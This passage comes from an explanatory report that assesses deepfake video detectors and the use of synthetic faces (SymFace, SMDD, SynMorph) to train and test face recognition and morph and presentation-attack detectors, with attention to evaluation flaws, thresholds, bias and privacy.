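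The same people may still have appeared in both the training and the test data. Neither paper's main text says whether the team put each person in only one set, and both leave the details of the split to a supplement. FakeAVCeleb has 39 fakes for every real video, so a random split would put almost every celebrity in both sets. A detector could then do better on the test because it had learned particular faces, voices or backgrounds.

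Training on one collection and testing on the other is a better test, because the people and recording conditions change along with the fakes. The table gives the AUC in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Gumbel-Softmax detector | Gumbel-Rao detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | FakeAVCeleb | 92.7 | 94.7 |
| SWAN-DF | FakeAVCeleb | 84.8 | 90.8 |
| SWAN-DF | SWAN-DF | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| FakeAVCeleb | SWAN-DF | 85.6 | 91.6 |

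When trained on the other collection, the Gumbel-Softmax detector scored nearly 8 points lower and the Gumbel-Rao detector nearly 4 points lower. An AUC of about 91% on an unfamiliar collection is a good result, and it's the best evidence that any of Ramachandra's video detectors work on new recordings.

However, neither paper reports repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is luck. When PN and colleagues raised K from 100 to 1,000 in the Gumbel-Rao detector, the AUC rose by 1.5 points at λ = 0.1 but fell by more than 3.5 points at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1. More averaging shouldn't make the gradient noisier, so these differences may just reflect chance in training. The 1-point lead on the combined data could easily be chance too. The lead across collections is larger, but the figures are strangely regular. It is exactly 6.0 points in both directions, and the lead within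 a collection is exactly 2.0 points in both tests. That may be a coincidence, and other researchers could check by rerunning the Gumbel-Rao code, which the team has put online.

Both papers report only AUC and accuracy in the main text. The supplements contain the curves that show how many fakes get through at each false-alarm rate, which a bank would need to choose a threshold. Neither paper reports a separate test of compressed or re-recorded videos in its main results.

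### Fakes from social media

Detectors have done much worse on deepfakes that people shared online. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 173 real and fake political videos that circulated on social media between 2018 and September 2025. Most were under a minute long and below 720p. The best of 15 detectors from universities and a US government programme had an AUC of 73.7%. The best of three commercial tools reached 78.0%, and GPT-5, a general chat model that OpenAI has since replaced, reached 85.3%.

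Their thresholds were also a problem. Hive Moderation's tool, which had the highest AUC of the commercial tools, missed 66% of the fakes, and GPT-5 missed 37%. Lin and colleagues interpret the 66% as a tendency to flag real videos, but it matches the tool's accuracy only if it is the share of fakes missed. All three commercial tools were less accurate than calling every video fake, which would have been right 81.5% of the time.

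GPT-5's lead may not carry over to identity checks. Lin and colleagues note that paid chat models can look up current information online, and well-known political fakes often have fact-checks. There is no published fact-check for a fake video of a customer sent to a bank.

Lin and colleagues didn't test any of Ramachandra's detectors. The university detectors they tested judged ten frames from each video without the sound, so PN and colleagues' systems might do better on fakes with cloned voices. But those detectors had also been trained on a large research collection with fakes from many generators, and that didn't prepare them well enough for videos from social media.

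## Can synthetic faces replace real ones for training and testing biometric systems?

Ramachandra's group has made synthetic faces that resemble real ones closely enough for some tests of recognition systems. But detectors the group trained only on synthetic faces made many mistakes on real ones. Because synthetic faces that work for one use may not work for another, researchers need separate evidence for training recognition systems, training attack detectors, and testing either.

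### Why researchers want substitutes

European data protection law gives biometric data special protection. In *Privacy-friendly Synthetic Data for the Development of Face Morphing Attack Detectors*, Damer, Fontanillo López and colleagues (2022) explain that a laboratory may need explicit consent from everyone pictured before it shares their photographs or reuses them for a new purpose. Those people can later withdraw their consent or ask for deletion, but the laboratory can't delete copies that others have already downloaded.

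*SynFacePAD 2023* (Fang, Huber and colleagues, 2023) reports that the creators of several large face collections, including VGGFace2 and MS-Celeb-1M, withdrew them mainly because of privacy and consent. Collections of morphs were already small, and Damer and colleagues found that most had no more than 1,000 morphs per method.

A generator can produce any number of invented people, but testing face recognition requires more than one picture of each. A test has to measure how often the system matches pictures of two different people and how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person. The second measurement requires mated samples, which are two or more images of one identity. Researchers also need mated samples for morph detectors that compare a passport photograph with a live picture.

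### Making several pictures of one invented person

Grimmer, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Generation of Non-Deterministic Synthetic Face Datasets Guided by Identity Priors*, started with 50,000 faces from StyleGAN, a GAN trained on photographs from Flickr. StyleGAN draws each face from a list of 512 numbers, w, which works like a position on a map: nearby positions give similar faces. Positions far from the centre tend to give poor images, so the team moved each one a quarter of the way inwards:

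w′ = w̄ + 0.75(w − w̄)

Here w̄ is the centre. The team then removed faces that were badly lit, turned too far from the camera or otherwise unsuitable for a border check, leaving 25,919 faces.

To vary a face, they needed to know which way to move on the map. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the 50,000 positions differ most. Moving in one of these directions can change pose, lighting and expression together, as happens between two real photographs. For a direction c, the software tries positions further and further from the start:

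w_i = w′ + 0.2 i c, for i = 1, 2, 3, …

At each step, StyleGAN generates a new face, and a recognition network called ArcFace compares it with the original. The software saves the new face if the similarity is at least 0.8, and stops at the first one that fails. The team used two directions to add two pictures to each original. After final filtering, their collection, SymFace, had 77,034 images.

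The ArcFace check keeps each identity consistent, but it also makes the collection too easy as a test. A real person can look so different in two photographs that a recognition system fails to match them, and a test needs to measure how often this happens. SymFace excludes any picture that was too different from the original according to ArcFace. Another recognition system could still fail on some of the remaining pairs, but probably on fewer than in real life.

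Grimmer and colleagues saw this effect when they scored the pairs with a second recognition network. Pairs of real photographs from FRGC, a collection taken under controlled conditions, had more low scores than the synthetic pairs. The team had expected their method to imitate natural variation better than editing one feature at a time. They measured the gap between real and synthetic scores with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. By this measure, editing the smile was the most realistic, with a divergence of 0.17, compared with 0.42 for their method, 0.72 for turning the head and 0.79 for changing the light.

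Other groups have since tried to add more variation. In *GANDiffFace*, Melzi (2023) used a GAN to invent people and then tuned diffusion models to show each person with different accessories, poses and backgrounds. FLUXSynID, described in a talk abstract on World Wide, makes a document-style photograph and a matching live capture of each invented person, the two kinds of image that a border gate compares.

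### Testing recognition systems

EU law restricts the use of travellers' border photographs to their original purpose, so developers can't freely use them for tests. Zhang, Grimmer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Applicability of Synthetic Data for Face Recognition*, examined whether StyleGAN faces could be used instead. They compared the synthetic faces with FRGC photographs on image quality and on ArcFace similarity scores for pairs of different people.

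One quality measure, FaceQnet, gave almost the same scores to real and synthetic images. Another, SER-FIQ, gave the synthetic images lower scores, which the team attributed to their wider range of head poses. The synthetic faces were better in one respect, because some of the real photographs in FRGC were blurred by people moving.

The synthetic people looked slightly more alike than the real people did, which could make a recognition system produce more false matches. Moving the faces closer to the centre of StyleGAN's latent space made the images cleaner but the people even more alike, so a large collection could contain less variety than one would expect from its size.

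Zhang and colleagues concluded that synthetic faces were suitable for realistic performance tests. Their evidence covers only half of such a test because they had no mated samples (different images of the same person). It is also weak at the low false match rates that matter most to border agencies. They drew 5,000 pairs of different identities from each collection and used a threshold at which about one pair in 1,000 should match by mistake. Around five false matches per collection are too few to show whether the error rates differ.

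Two of the team, Zhang and Busch (2021), were more cautious when they presented this work and the SymFace results later that year in *AI Supporting the Evaluation of Face Recognition Technology*. They called synthetic data "not fit for purpose to completely assess operational systems", but considered it suitable for testing workload, such as how many comparisons a system can handle. They advised testers to report accuracy on both synthetic and real data.

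That advice applies to SAFE, which plans to use synthetic faces in tests where real data are scarce or sensitive. According to NTNU, the centre will also study the quality, diversity and realism of the generated faces.

### Training morph detectors

Blending leaves traces in synthetic faces as well as real ones, so a morph detector might learn from either. Damer and colleagues used this idea to build a training set called SMDD. They generated 500,000 faces with a version of StyleGAN2 and set half aside for training. They kept the 50,000 with the best quality scores from that half, left 25,000 of them unaltered and made morphs from the rest. After they removed morphs with obvious flaws, 15,000 morphs remained.

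Ramachandra helped organise a 2022 competition in which teams could train detectors only on these images. *SYN-MAD 2022* (Huber, Boutros and colleagues, 2022) describes seven entries from six teams. The organisers tested them on 204 genuine photographs of 102 real people and 4,483 morphs made from those photographs. They made the morphs with five methods, only one of which, OpenCV, had also been used for the training morphs.

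The winner was MorphHRNet, from the University of Ljubljana. The baseline was MixFaceNet, a small network. The table shows the percentage of morphs each missed at two false-alarm rates.

| Morphing method | Baseline, 20% false alarms | MorphHRNet, 20% false alarms | Baseline, 1% false alarms | MorphHRNet, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | 3.8 | 1.6 | 36.4 | 67.0 |
| FaceMorpher | 2.9 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 31.2 |
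| Webmorph | 17.6 | 4.2 | 74.0 | 90.2 |
| MIPGAN-I | 14.5 | 13.0 | 75.8 | 89.8 |
| MIPGAN-II | 20.6 | 6.1 | 81.6 | 84.2 |

The organisers ranked the entries at a 20% false-alarm rate, where MorphHRNet beat the baseline on every morphing method. But no passport office could wrongly flag one in five honest applicants. At a 1% false-alarm rate, MorphHRNet did worse than the baseline on every method. The 1% results are rough, since 1% of 204 photographs is only two, but they give no reason to prefer MorphHRNet in practice.

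The Ljubljana team also used real faces to develop MorphHRNet. It trained the model on synthetic images but chose the final version partly by its results on morphs of real people. Some of those morphs came from the same photo collection as the test, although the organisers had not told the teams which collection they would use. The developers of the four best-ranked entries all checked their work on morphs of real faces, while those of the three lowest-ranked entries did not. Seven entries are too few to prove that these checks affected the ranking, but the competition did not test synthetic data alone.

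It also included no detectors trained on real faces for comparison. Ramachandra's group made that comparison with SynMorph, its dataset of 2,350 synthetic people, half men and half women. The group used StyleGAN2 to generate a neutral, front-facing portrait of each person. It then made small changes to age and lighting to produce passport-style pictures, and larger changes, including to pose and expression, to produce pictures like those from a border gate. It also made more than 100,000 morphs with each of two methods, one based on landmarks and the other on a GAN.

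For real data, the group used the same photographs of 140 people as in its vision transformer study. Two single-image detectors made very few errors when the group trained and tested them on SynMorph, even on morphs made with a method left out of training. Their error rates were high when the group tested them on the real photographs. Detectors that compare two images had the same problem.

Training on both real and synthetic images reduced the errors on real photographs, but one detector, Xception, still did slightly worse than when it trained on real photographs alone. For Xception, photographs of fewer than 140 real people were more useful for training than images of 2,000 synthetic ones.

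These results are also evidence against testing detectors only on synthetic faces. A developer who tested that way would have seen almost no errors and missed the failure on real photographs. One likely cause of this gap is that StyleGAN2 generated both the genuine images and the faces in the morphs, so the detectors could rely on differences that don't exist between real photographs and their morphs.

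In 2025, *Exploration of Incremental Synthetic Non-Morphed Images for Single Morphing Attack Detection* reported that adding a controlled number of synthetic images to existing data could improve morph detection across datasets.

### Training detectors for printed photos and screens

Ramachandra also helped organise SynFacePAD, a similar competition on presentation attacks. The training set had 25,000 synthetic faces as genuine samples and 78,800 attacks made by showing those faces to cameras on paper or on a screen. The organisers tested 11 entries on four datasets of real people.

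Fang and colleagues report that, at a 20% false-alarm rate, the winner missed 4.4% of attacks in the first collection, 9.1% in the second, 49.1% in the third and 72.4% in the fourth. Flagging a fifth of all samples at random would have missed 80% of attacks. On the fourth collection, a ResNet baseline missed 33.3% and the best entry missed 12.9%. The third collection included photographs with the eyes cut out, an attack absent from the training data.

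Another weakness of the training set was that its attack images had passed through a camera, while its genuine faces came straight from the generator. A detector could therefore learn to flag any image with signs of a camera, which in real use would include images of every honest customer. Synthetic faces may work better as a supplement to real ones. In *SynthASpoof*, Fang (2023) reports that adding them to a limited set of real training data consistently improved detection.

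In both competitions, the organisers set each threshold using the real genuine images in the test. An operator who trained a detector only on synthetic faces would still need real photographs to set its threshold.

### Training recognition systems

Training a recognition network requires varied pictures of many people. Grimmer and colleagues hoped their method would reduce the need for large training sets, but they didn't train a recognition system on SymFace. SymFace has about three similar pictures per person, so a network trained on it would probably have learned little about how much a face can change.

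Newer generators offer more variety, but researchers disagree about whether it is enough. Geissbühler, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Synthetic Face Datasets Generation via Latent Space Exploration from Brownian Identity Diffusion*, call earlier results promising but say it is still unclear whether generators can supply diverse enough data. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), however, argues that synthetic data sets can achieve reliable recognition without compromising privacy.

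### Inherited bias and leaked identities

A face generator reproduces gaps in its training photographs. Grimmer and colleagues limited the synthetic SymFace dataset to adults because StyleGAN's training data contained too few young children and older people. Researchers therefore can't use SymFace to check whether a recognition system works equally well for those groups.

Selecting which synthetic faces to include can correct some imbalances. SynMorph has equal numbers of men and women, while the real photographs in the same study show 93 men and 47 women. Selection can also add bias. Damer and colleagues kept only the 20% of their synthetic faces that software rated most useful for recognition. If that software underrates faces from one ethnic group, the filter will remove a larger share of those faces.

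In 2024 Ramachandra and colleagues explored altering the apparent ethnicity of faces as another way to diversify a collection. This is difficult because recognition systems also use facial features to tell people apart. An altered face that still matches the original adds a new appearance but not a new person, while one that doesn't match can't serve as a mated sample. Flaws left by the editing could also lower the image quality and make the altered group seem harder to recognise than it is.

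Synthetic faces may not protect privacy either. A generator can memorise a training photograph and produce a near copy, and *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) warns that synthetic data sets can expose real identities. Grimmer and colleagues compared their invented people with one another but didn't report comparing them with the Flickr photographs.

Such a check is difficult because the Flickr collection has 70,000 images. At a threshold that wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of strangers, each synthetic face would match about 70 images by chance. Researchers would need a much stricter threshold, and would then have to inspect the closest matches by eye.

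Removing the copies would not resolve the question of consent. SymFace, SMDD and SynMorph all use generators trained on those photographs, which StyleGAN's developers collected from Flickr.
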